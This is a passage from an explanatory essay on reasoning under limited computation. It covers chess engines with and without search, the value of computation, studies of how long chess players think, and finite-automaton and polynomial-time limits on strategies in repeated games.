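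Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play from such estimates alone. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and used 8,864 days of computing time. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The program uses a network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest estimate.

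The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz games, which allow a few minutes per player. (On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 100 points higher can expect to score about 64%.) Memorisation cannot explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. On the same scale, Stockfish was rated 2711 in a tournament where it had 50 milliseconds per legal move, as it did when producing the training data. The network also sometimes drifted between winning plans without finishing the game, much like the Pacman program. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish check the five best moves and choose one whenever all five seemed more than 99% certain to win, so their program used some search.

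They described 2895 as grandmaster level against humans. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also calls a Leela network without search grandmaster level, and reports that the network won all five games against one player rated above 2100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the term. Online ratings are much higher than ratings from games played in person, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls players must use to earn the title.

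Later networks do as well with far less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed around the geometry of the board and trained on moves that Leela had chosen by search. It was rated 2374 and used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, while the largest network from 2024 was rated 2299 and used 427 billion, about 56 times as many. The margins of error, about 37 points each way, leave some doubt about which is stronger. Size alone doesn't explain strength. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three 2024 networks again on another scale, and the middle one, with 136 million parameters, was rated 2584, above the largest at 2505.

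The remaining weakness of these networks is mostly in deep tactics. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same Leela network on forced checkmates. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Further training through self-play improved its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to about 81%, but raised its rating by at most about 17 points. When they instead trained it further on puzzles alone, it solved more puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points.

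Search during the game still adds a lot. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Better evaluation also helps a program that searches. Monroe and colleagues' network added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine, which went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Both engines search, and the rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) put Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026.

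### How much training a search is worth

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks, which differed in size and length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. A program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move.

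This exchange does not always save computation, because training has to improve play in every position that might come up, while a search has to improve only one move. Suppose training a network takes as much computation as searching on each of a million moves. Ten times the training then takes as much extra computation as nine million searches, and it saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search on each move. The savings exceed the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. A program that plays constantly will reach that number, but someone who expects to play the game once would do better to search.

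The rate of fifteen to ten comes from one small game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows steadily with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones on trading training for search. Recent chess results point in the same direction without giving a rate. In *CHSM8*, a rival network, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its own search, which took 30 times as long per move. The *CHSM8* networks scored between 48% and 60% against it without searching. The two projects differed in design and data as well as in the amount of training.

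### How far to search and where to set the standard

None of this determines when a player should stop searching. Weld recommends iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and plays the best move found when time runs out. The program always has a move ready, but somebody still has to decide how much time to give it. If the last tenfold increase in search adds 137 points, whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the player could do with the time.

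Satisficing leaves a similar gap, because the agent still needs a way to set its aspiration level. Simon showed that a seller can sometimes calculate the best one. On each day, she should accept any offer above the price she can expect to get if she refuses. Suppose she receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. On the last day she has to accept any offer, and the average offer is $16,000, so her aspiration level on the second day is $16,000. If she refuses the first day's offer, she can then expect to get $16,667 on average, so that is her aspiration level on the first day.

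To work this out, however, the seller needs the probabilities of all future offers, which she would not need to apply a standard she already had. Simon expected a seller without this information to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. He granted that an optimal amount of persistence could be defined if the agent could measure the payoffs and the cost of finding options in the same units, but he objected that agents generally do not know these costs. Theorists who treat each further computation as a decision reply that an agent can at least estimate them.

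## The case for treating each computation as a decision

A seller who doesn't know what another week of searching will bring can still estimate whether it is worth the trouble, and a chess player can do the same for another minute of thought. The British statistician I. J. Good built an account of rationality on such estimates. He pointed out in a 1952 paper that calculation takes time and effort, and that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) reports that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz credits Good with being the first to include this time and effort in a theory of how agents ought to decide.

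Good later distinguished two types of rationality. A type I agent maximises expected utility as if thinking used no resources, while a type II agent first subtracts the utility lost by thinking. Suppose finding the best move would raise a player's chance of winning from 60% to 62%, but the time spent would lower it by five percentage points later in the game. A type I agent would find the best move, while a type II agent would play the move she already has. Simon's satisficer also stops early, but she does so when an option meets her standard, whereas the type II agent stops when she expects too little from further thought.

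### Probabilities that change through thought alone

To apply type II rationality, a player needs probabilities for what her own analysis will show. But standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from a given position, so a player who is certain of the rules cannot consistently put the chance of a forced win at 70%. Good nevertheless thought that such probabilities made sense. A player may start at 70%, analyse for ten minutes without learning any new fact about the world, and end at 90%. Good called such probabilities "evolving", and later "dynamic".

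The philosopher Ian Hacking generalized the difficulty in a 1967 article, "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He argued that the usual axioms describe an agent who already knows every logical consequence of what she knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. People can know one statement, know that it implies a second, and still not know the second because they haven't put the two together. Savage admitted in the same year that his theory would require someone betting on a distant digit of π to work out the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed that whatever a person has not yet ruled out should count as possible for her, so that working something out can change her probabilities, much as an observation can.

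Defenders of the axioms reply that a bookmaker can sell anyone who violates them a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But if the violation concerns a chess position, the bookmaker has to solve the position to know which bets to sell, so a player is safe from a bookmaker who knows no more about the position than she does. Once the axioms no longer determine the probabilities for an unfinished calculation, it is harder to say which ones are reasonable. A chess program can at least check its probabilities against a record of how often further search changed its evaluation of similar positions.

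### The value of a computation

An agent that assigns probabilities to the results of its calculations can estimate the value of a calculation, as it would the value of a piece of information. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Ronald Howard with the first mathematical treatment of the value of information, which he published in 1966. Between 1988 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory for computation.

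At any moment, the agent has an action that currently looks best. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the action the agent finally chooses. The agent subtracts a penalty, which in a game is mainly for the time used, and keeps computing as long as some computation's value exceeds its penalty. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the full version, which also counts the benefits and penalties of any further computations the agent makes.

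Suppose a player has two moves. Move A is worth 0.50, and move B is worth either 0.75 or 0.15 with equal chance, for an average of 0.45. If she doesn't compute further, she plays A and expects 0.50. If she first computes what B is worth, half the time she finds that it is worth 0.75 and plays it, and the other half she finds that it is worth 0.15 and plays A. Her expected result is then the average of 0.75 and 0.50, or 0.625. The computation raises her expected result by 0.125, so it is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

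A computation that cannot change the choice has no value, however much the player learns from it. If more analysis could only show that A is worth 0.48 or 0.52, she would play A either way. A computation is often worth more when its result is less certain. If B were equally likely to be worth 0.90 or 0, its average would still be 0.45, but she would gain 0.20 on average by finding out which value is correct.

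Apart from the time and other resources it uses, a computation never has negative expected value for an agent whose probabilities are right, because she can ignore the result and keep her original move. Nau and Beal found games in which deeper search made decisions worse, but their programs treated every estimate as accurate. An agent who allowed for the errors would have given the deeper results less weight.

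### Why looking one computation ahead can fail

To work out the full value of a computation, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, which can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore have their agent assume that it will act after at most one more computation, and that each computation changes the estimated value of only one move.

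The first assumption can make the agent stop too soon. Suppose A is again worth 0.50, while B starts an attack that is worth 1 if two separate lines both work and 0 otherwise. Each line has an even chance of working, so B's expected value is 0.25. If the player checks one line and it fails, she plays A. If it works, B's expected value rises to 0.50, the same as A's. She expects 0.50 either way, so checking one line gains nothing, and a player who looks only one computation ahead plays A at once.

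If she can check both lines, she has a one in four chance of finding that both work, in which case she plays B and gets 1. Otherwise she plays A and gets 0.50, so her average is 0.625, a gain of 0.125 before subtracting anything for the checks. She needs the second check only if the first line works, so she makes 1.5 checks on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each check lowers her payoff by less than about 0.083.

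Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2014) that whenever an agent who looks one computation ahead would continue, the optimal agent would continue too. Looking only one step ahead can therefore make an agent stop too early, but never too late. Stopping too early is a common problem in programs that compare moves by simulating many games. One more simulation rarely changes which move is ahead, so, as *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) notes, its one-step value is often exactly zero even when a larger batch would be worth the time. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) adds that a computation in a game tree not only updates an existing estimate but also opens up new positions for the program to examine, and that a one-step calculation leaves out what the program might gain by examining them.

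### Choosing which games to simulate

Russell and Wefald used their method to control search in an Othello program. Hay and colleagues call the results encouraging, but their own experiments on Go show more clearly how much the approach can gain. They studied programs that evaluate moves by simulating random continuations to the end of the game. These programs often decide which continuation to simulate next with UCT, a rule from 2006 that treats moves like slot machines with unknown payouts.

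Hay and colleagues argue that the comparison with slot machines is wrong. A gambler loses real money on every bad pull, so she has reason to avoid machines that have paid badly. Simulating a loss takes no more computation than simulating a win, so a program can reasonably examine a move that looks poor but might turn out to be the best. Slot-machine rules are also designed for an endless series of pulls, so they include no criterion for when to stop simulating and move.

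Hay and colleagues found that the best computation can depend on the value of an option that the computation does not examine. In one of their examples, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent already knows the value of a third. Each computation reveals the value of one uncertain option and subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If the third option is worth 0, starting with the first option gives a net gain of 0.05, against about 0.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, starting with the second is better, with a net gain of 0.20 against 0.14. A rule that scores each option separately therefore cannot choose correctly in both cases.

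They also proved that the average number of computations an optimal agent performs is at most the utility it would gain from perfect information divided by the utility it loses per computation. If perfect information would add 0.125 and each simulation subtracts 0.001, the agent runs at most 125 simulations on average. A particular run can be much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. If each simulation subtracts little enough, the agent should continue whenever the second option's successes and failures are equal or differ by one. From a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3), so the agent could continue past any given number of simulations.

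Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule as a compromise. An agent using it looks any number of computations ahead but assumes that they will all concern the same option. The agent would find the attack in the earlier example, since both checks concern move B. In 1,000 simulated problems with 25 options each, the blinkered rule did significantly better than every other rule they tried. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because the agent soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

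For Go, they modified a program called Pachi. The modified version used estimates of the value of information to decide which of its available moves to simulate, and UCT to choose the later moves within each simulation. Once no simulation seemed worth more than a fixed threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a 9×9 board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the version that used UCT throughout, about the win rate expected from a 100-point rating lead.

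The advantage was greatest for budgets of intermediate size. With few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little on later moves. The 64% is the best result Hay and colleagues report from a trial of several thresholds, so it may overstate the method's advantage. Their opponent was also not Pachi's strongest engine. They set the threshold by experiment because they had no reliable way to calculate what a saved simulation would be worth on a later move.

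### Choosing a program when running it has a cost

Halpern and Pass also make computation part of the decision, but their agent chooses a whole program at the start instead of one computation at a time. Each program has a complexity, which may stand for its running time, memory use or length, or for the difficulty of finding it. The agent's utility depends on this complexity and on the action the program recommends, and she picks the program with the highest expected utility.

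The agent may be unsure how long a program will run or whether its answer will be right, although both are mathematical facts. Halpern and Pass allow for this kind of ignorance, which Hacking described, by including "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. It also matters whether she chooses her program before or after she sees the problem. For any particular number, either a program that just prints "prime" or one that just prints "not prime" gives the right answer immediately, but she may not know which to run even after seeing the number. If she has to choose beforehand, she needs a program that works for every number, and she may not have a fast one.

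The framework gives a value to information that helps only with computing. Suppose a safe contains a secret number that is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the number inside, so by the usual measure they are worth nothing. But they reduce the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time to try about a million combinations, learning those digits raises her expected winnings from roughly 95 cents to $1,000,000.

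The usual measure of information's value can also be too high. Suppose an agent earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, and an informant offers to reveal the number if the agent can factor the product of two large primes. If computing were free, the offer would be worth 99, since a blind guess earns 1 on average. If factoring is as hard as most experts believe, the offer is worth almost nothing.

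Halpern and Pass use the same framework to explain some habits that psychologists regard as biases, such as giving early evidence more weight than later evidence. Suppose someone earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely answers is true, and each signal she reads is right 70% of the time. She will be right 70% of the time if she follows one signal, 78.4% if she follows the majority of three and 83.7% if she follows the majority of five. If reading each signal deducts 0.03 from her payoff, the second and third together add 0.084 to her expected earnings for a deduction of 0.06, but the fourth and fifth add only 0.053 for the same deduction. If she has to fix the number in advance, she should read three and ignore the rest.

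Two people given the same evidence can reach opposite beliefs if each stops reading once confident enough. If the early evidence favours one answer and the later evidence favours the other more strongly, the person who already leaned towards the first answer may become confident and stop, while the other person reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion.

In a third example, Harvard professors who already had a health plan switched to a new one much less often than newly hired professors chose it. Someone fairly happy with her plan may reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives is not worth the effort, while a newcomer has to compare them anyway.

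These explanations show that a cost of thinking could produce the biases, but they don't measure it. A modeller with enough freedom in choosing costs could make the framework fit many patterns of behaviour. In some cases, people were even more likely to stick with what they had when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass suggest that this may be because starting an analysis costs more when there are more alternatives. They also concede that working out the agent's probabilities for how programs will behave takes computation.

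*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) contrasts two ways of modeling limited computation. One subtracts from the agent's utility for the computation it uses. The other subtracts nothing but restricts which programs the agent can use, typically to machines with a fixed number of internal states.

### How long chess players think

Online chess servers record how long each move takes, so researchers can test whether people spend thinking time where it helps most. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games on Lichess in 2019 for *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They left out the first 14 single moves of each game, which players often prepare in advance, and everything after the 75th.

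To estimate how much thinking could help in a position, they ran Stockfish twice. A search to depth 1 gave the move a player might choose with almost no thought, and a search to depth 15 gave a close approximation to the best move. The benefit of computation was the difference in win probability between the two moves, as estimated by the deeper search. If both searches gave the same move, the benefit was zero.

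In all 11 time limits studied, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in each case. The relationship is clear in the averages but weak for individual moves, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within a player's game. It was somewhat stronger among higher-rated players, even when Russek and colleagues replaced the depth-1 search with a program trained to imitate weaker players.

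A player cannot know the benefit of a computation before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the depth-1 values of five candidate moves as uncertain and asked how much a player could expect to gain by resolving that uncertainty. This measure predicted thinking time better, even in positions where the deeper search confirmed the first choice. It still relies on some information that players would not have, because the assumed uncertainty about each move comes from the difference between its shallow and deep evaluations.

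Russek and colleagues also estimated how much spending time on a move lowers a player's chance of winning, using how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. The loss grows faster than in proportion to the time spent, and it is larger when the clock is low. A player who balanced this loss against the benefit of thinking would think longer as the benefit rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the Lichess players did this on average. Such a player would also speed up as their time ran down, but the Lichess players moved fastest near the beginning and end of their time and slowest in between. Russek and colleagues suggest that prepared openings may explain the quick early moves.

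Other mechanisms could produce some of the same results. In many tasks, people's response times rise with the logarithm of the number of options or the difficulty of the choice, which would also make thinking time level off. Russek and colleagues reply that this would not explain the effects of the time limit and the seconds added after each move. They do not claim that players estimate the value of thinking, and a player who slows down when a position looks tricky might behave much the same way. The data therefore support the theory more as a rough description of how people spend their time than as an account of how they decide to do so.

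A measure based on one move may also miss some of the benefit of thinking. Schut, Russek and colleagues found in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* that players learn more when they think longer and have more varied experience. A minute of thought that adds little to the current move may therefore still improve play in later games.

### Planning depth and practice

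Thinking time does not show how far ahead a player looks. Psychologists often study planning with a two-step task, and *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that a person can explore all of its possibilities. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, but its rules take a minute to learn.

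Researchers inferred how people plan in a game by fitting a program to their moves. The program scores positions by counting patterns such as three in a row, searches the most promising lines of play first, drops those that look bad, and occasionally overlooks a pattern. For 40 people who played against each other, it predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to, and its predictions of their thinking times correlated with the actual times at 0.35 on average. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares it searched correlated with where they looked at 0.54.

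Another 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Between the first session and the last, their ratings rose by about 90 points and their estimated planning depth rose by about one move. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' evaluation of patterns did not improve and may have lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, planning depth rose by about 0.9 moves. Their evaluation of patterns was poorer than the laboratory players' at the start, and it also improved.

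When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned about 0.6 moves deeper with the longest limit than with the shortest, but their ratings did not rise. In the fitted program, they also overlooked patterns more often when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search. A player who assumed that every extra second would improve her move would therefore have overestimated the benefit of thinking longer.

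The absolute planning depths are less certain than the increase with experience. The program's estimate of four to six moves is higher than the depth players reported, partly because the program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the choice, the estimates fell, but experienced players still planned further ahead than less experienced ones.

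Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognise more patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss the experiments as a contribution to that debate. The results are compatible with both explanations. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in these patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. If so, practice reduces the time each computation takes, and a type II agent would respond by doing more of them.

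## The case for limiting the strategies a player can carry out

A theorist can also keep the payoffs unchanged and assume that each player maximises utility only over the strategies that a machine of limited size or speed can carry out. Nearly all strategies for the hundred-round prisoner's dilemma need more memory than any person or computer has. Removing them leaves a different game, which can have very different equilibria.

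Neyman traces two such limits to a 1981 survey by the game theorist Robert Aumann. One restricts players to finite automata, which Hernandez and Solan describe as a common way of modelling bounded rationality. The other restricts players' recall, so a move can depend only on the last few rounds.

### Tit for tat as a machine with two states

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and begins in one of them. One rule determines its move in each state, and another determines its next state from its current state and the other player's latest move. Its size is its number of states.

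A machine that plays tit for tat needs two states. It cooperates in state C and defects in state D. It starts in C, and after each round it goes to C if the other player cooperated and to D if the other player defected. Against a player who cooperates, defects twice and cooperates again, the machine cooperates in the first two rounds and defects in the next two.

| Round | State | Machine's move | Other player's move | Machine's payoff | Next state |
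|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | C | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | C |
| **2** | C | Cooperate | Defect | −5 | D |
| **3** | D | Defect | Defect | −3 | D |
| **4** | D | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | C |

A machine that always defects needs only one state. In general, the number of states a strategy needs equals the number of different plans it can have for the rest of the game. Tit for tat needs only two, because its next move depends only on the previous round.

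### Why a small machine cannot count to the last round

A player facing tit for tat for 100 rounds gains by cooperating for 99 and then defecting, but a machine needs 100 states to do this. The other player cooperates in every round up to round 100, so the machine's state in each round depends only on its state in the round before. A machine with 99 states or fewer must return to an earlier state by round 100, and then repeats the same cycle. It has therefore already been in its round 100 state in an earlier round, when it cooperated, so it cooperates again.

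Defecting earlier lowers a machine's score. A machine that first defects in round 99 gains 2 points, but tit for tat then defects in round 100, where the machine gets at best −3 instead of 3. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives the general rule that tit for tat against itself is an equilibrium if the machines must have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

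Limited recall has a similar effect. If both players cooperate through round 99, a player who remembers only the last ten rounds has the same memories before round 99 as before round 100, so her strategy must prescribe the same move in both rounds.

### Keeping a larger machine busy

Neyman showed that players can cooperate in equilibrium even if their machines have far more states than there are rounds. His paper *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) still assumes that players maximise utility exactly and know each other's payoffs. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and the limit on each machine's size is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. If k is 3 and a million rounds is enough, the limits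 can be anywhere from 100 to 10^18 states, and with the payoffs used here each player averages at least 2.67 per round in that equilibrium, compared with 3 for constant cooperation.

A machine with more than T states could count to the last round, so the equilibrium has to use up the machine's states on something else. The University of Illinois slides outline how *On complexity as bounded rationality* (Yannakakis and Papadimitriou, 1994) does this. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, called a "business card", and the players then even out any difference in their scores. After that, they repeatedly cooperate for a number of rounds and then play back a combination of the two cards, for example by cooperating where the cards agree and defecting where they differ. Only a player who remembers both cards can do this. If either player deviates, the other defects for the rest of the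 game.

Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds. The cards are ten moves long, the players take ten rounds to even out their scores, and each cycle has 190 rounds of cooperation and ten of playback. There are 1,024 possible cards, and a machine needs a separate set of states for each one it might receive. It needs about 216,000 states to follow the schedule, and about a million if it also counts the remaining 980 rounds for every card.

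If the limit is 216,000 states, a machine has none to spare. To defect in the last round after receiving one particular card, it would need several hundred more, and it could free them only by not remembering several other cards. It would then gain 2 points if it received the first card and lose thousands if it received one of the forgotten ones. Since all the cards are equally likely, the change would lower its average score.

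The cards also reduce the players' payoffs slightly. In this example the players average about 2.8 per round, because they get 0 per round on average in the opening exchange and both defect in about half of the playback rounds. The loss shrinks in longer games because the cards can stay short. Sixty moves allow about 10^18 different cards, enough to use up all the states of a machine with that many.

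### How large the machines may be

The length of the cards also limits where the method works. A card has to be roughly as long as the logarithm of the number of states, so if that logarithm grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the cards take up a shrinking share of the game. Theorists call such limits on the number of states subexponential. According to the University of Illinois slides, Yannakakis and Papadimitriou found equilibria arbitrarily close to full cooperation for all subexponential limits.

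Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) covers two-player games in general and requires a subexponential size limit on only one of the two machines. According to his survey, the smaller machine's limit must keep growing as the games get longer, but the logarithm of that limit must become negligible compared with the number of rounds. The other machine can be any size that is at least as large.

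The theorem also requires that some feasible pair of average payoffs give each player more than the other can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least −3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation meets this requirement. Equilibria can then come close to any feasible pair of average payoffs in which neither player gets less than −3. For example, the first player gets 4 and the second gets −1 if both cooperate in half of the rounds and only the second cooperates in the rest. Players with limited memory can therefore sustain very unequal agreements as well as equal ones.

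If the limit on every machine's size grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, it has no effect. In the hundred-round game, a machine with 2^100 − 1 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, can carry out any strategy, because it has one state for each possible history of the other player's moves. If machines can be that large, every equilibrium again results in constant defection.

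### Whether anyone would use such machines

Sustaining cooperation by using up a machine's memory looks contrived. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this the main drawback of the automata approach, since the players must follow a pattern so complex that it takes all of a machine's capacity. It adds that any noise makes such patterns collapse. In the example above, one mistaken move during a playback would lead to hundreds of rounds of mutual defection.

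The objection is weaker when the machines have fewer states than there are rounds, because two tit-for-tat players don't need cards or playbacks. But they are also vulnerable to noise. If one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 0 per round until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

Using other kinds of machine partly answers this objection. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) matches a finite automaton against a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium outcome if the machines are simple enough and the game is long enough, even when the automaton has more states than there are rounds. Neyman thinks his equilibria would remain equilibria if the machines could choose their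 moves or their next states at random. Neither reply solves the problem of noise.

Neyman says that every approach to limiting strategies has advantages and drawbacks, and he does not claim that automata are the best one. His theorems show that perfect maximisers could cooperate if their memory were limited, but not that this is why people cooperate.

### Players limited to polynomial time

A finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory, while a computer can use more time and memory on larger problems. Theorists therefore also study players whose programs must run in polynomial time.

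Yannakakis and Papadimitriou considered games in which nobody has listed all the payoffs, but a program can quickly calculate any one of them from descriptions of the game and the two strategies. According to the University of Illinois slides, it is an NP question whether a player has a reply worth at least a given amount, and an EXPTIME question whether the first player gets at least that amount in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The question of whether some equilibrium gives both players at least that amount belongs to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Finding an equilibrium may therefore be infeasible even when calculating any single payoff is fast.

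There was reason to hope that equilibria would be easier to find in infinitely repeated games. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, gives a way to construct many of them. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player replies as well as possible. For any combination of average payoffs that the players can achieve together and that gives each at least their minimax payoff, the players can agree on a repeating schedule of moves that produces it. If anyone departs from the schedule, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever.

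In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is −3. A player who breaks an agreement to cooperate gains 2 once, then gets −3 instead of 3 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is better if each round counts for at least a quarter as much as the one before.

### Why a third player makes equilibria hard to find

To use the folk theorem, players have to work out how to punish one another. With two players, this means solving a zero-sum game, which takes polynomial time. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used this fact in 2005 to design a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium. With three players, *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that even approximating the minimax payoff to within a small enough error is NP-hard.

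Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a network of n points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour. Player 3 picks one of them and guesses which point that player named. Player 3 gets 1 if the guess is right or the two answers cannot belong to one valid colouring, and 0 otherwise. If a valid colouring exists, the first two players can follow it and choose their points at random, which holds player 3 to 1/n on average. If none exists, player 3 can always average at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). For ten points these payoffs are 0.100 and about 0.103, so anyone who could calculate the minimax payoff accurately enough to distinguish them would know whether the network has a valid colouring.

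Players might still find some other equilibrium without knowing the minimax payoffs. To rule this out in general, Borgs and colleagues took an arbitrary one-shot game and added a player called the kibitzer, someone who comments on other people's play. The kibitzer names one of the original players and suggests a different action. If that action would have earned the player more in the original game than the one they chose, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. All other payoffs are zero.

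Suppose the original game is the prisoner's dilemma and both players cooperate. The kibitzer can name the first player and suggest defecting. Defecting would have raised that player's payoff from 3 to 5, so the kibitzer collects the difference of 2. The kibitzer can collect something on average whenever the original players are not at a Nash equilibrium of the original game. But every player can guarantee an average of at least zero, and the payoffs sum to zero, so in equilibrium each player averages exactly zero. The original players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round, and repeating the game gives them no easier alternative.

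Finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is thus as hard as finding one for a one-shot game with two. Borgs and colleagues proved that the repeated-game problem is PPAD-complete, using possibly randomized translations between problems. The result holds even for suitable approximate equilibria and when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. They also concluded that, if PPAD-complete problems are intractable, no fast learning rule for games in general can always be the best reply to other players who use the same rule.

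### Hiding the punishment from the player being punished

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accepted this proof but rejected the conclusion that equilibria of repeated games are intractable. They argued that people want fast ways to find equilibria partly because players have limited computing power, so the same limit should apply to a player who considers deviating from an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues required equilibrium strategies to be fast but tested them against every possible deviation, including ones that no fast program could carry out. Their machines also kept no private memory between rounds. Halpern and colleagues gave the machines such memory and considered only deviations that run in polynomial time.

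With these changes, the punishing players can coordinate in secret. The strategy has three stages.

1. The players follow a fixed sequence of moves for as long as nobody departs from it.
2. If someone does, the others publish encryption keys through their moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of them chooses a random number, called a seed, and sends it to each of the others in encrypted form, again through moves in the game.
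3. The punishing players use the seed to generate a series of joint actions that looks random to anyone without it, and they play these actions for ever.

The player being punished sees every move but cannot decrypt the seed in polynomial time, so they can expect at most a negligible gain over the minimax payoff.

Sharing secret random choices makes punishment much easier to calculate. In the colouring game, players 1 and 2 could use the seed to name the same random point and the same colour in each round. Their answers would never conflict, and player 3 would win only 1/n of the time, whether or not the network had a valid colouring. In general, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the best coordinated punishment in polynomial time. An opponent with unlimited computing power could decrypt the seed and predict every move, so the answer depends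 on limiting the deviating player's computing power.

Halpern and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of players and fixed bounds on the payoffs, a polynomial-time algorithm can find strategies that form an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game. The most a player can gain by switching strategies shrinks as the games get larger. The players must care enough about later rounds, because a player who deviates may do well while the others are exchanging encryption keys. The proof also assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

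Endless punishment may also hurt the punishers, so they might prefer not to carry it out. Halpern and colleagues therefore gave a second version in which the players return to the original sequence after a limited time. This version has to work from any point in the game, whatever the machines hold in memory. That is difficult because, for every published key, some program has the matching secret key built in. To deal with this, the players use each key only briefly, so that knowing one is worth little.

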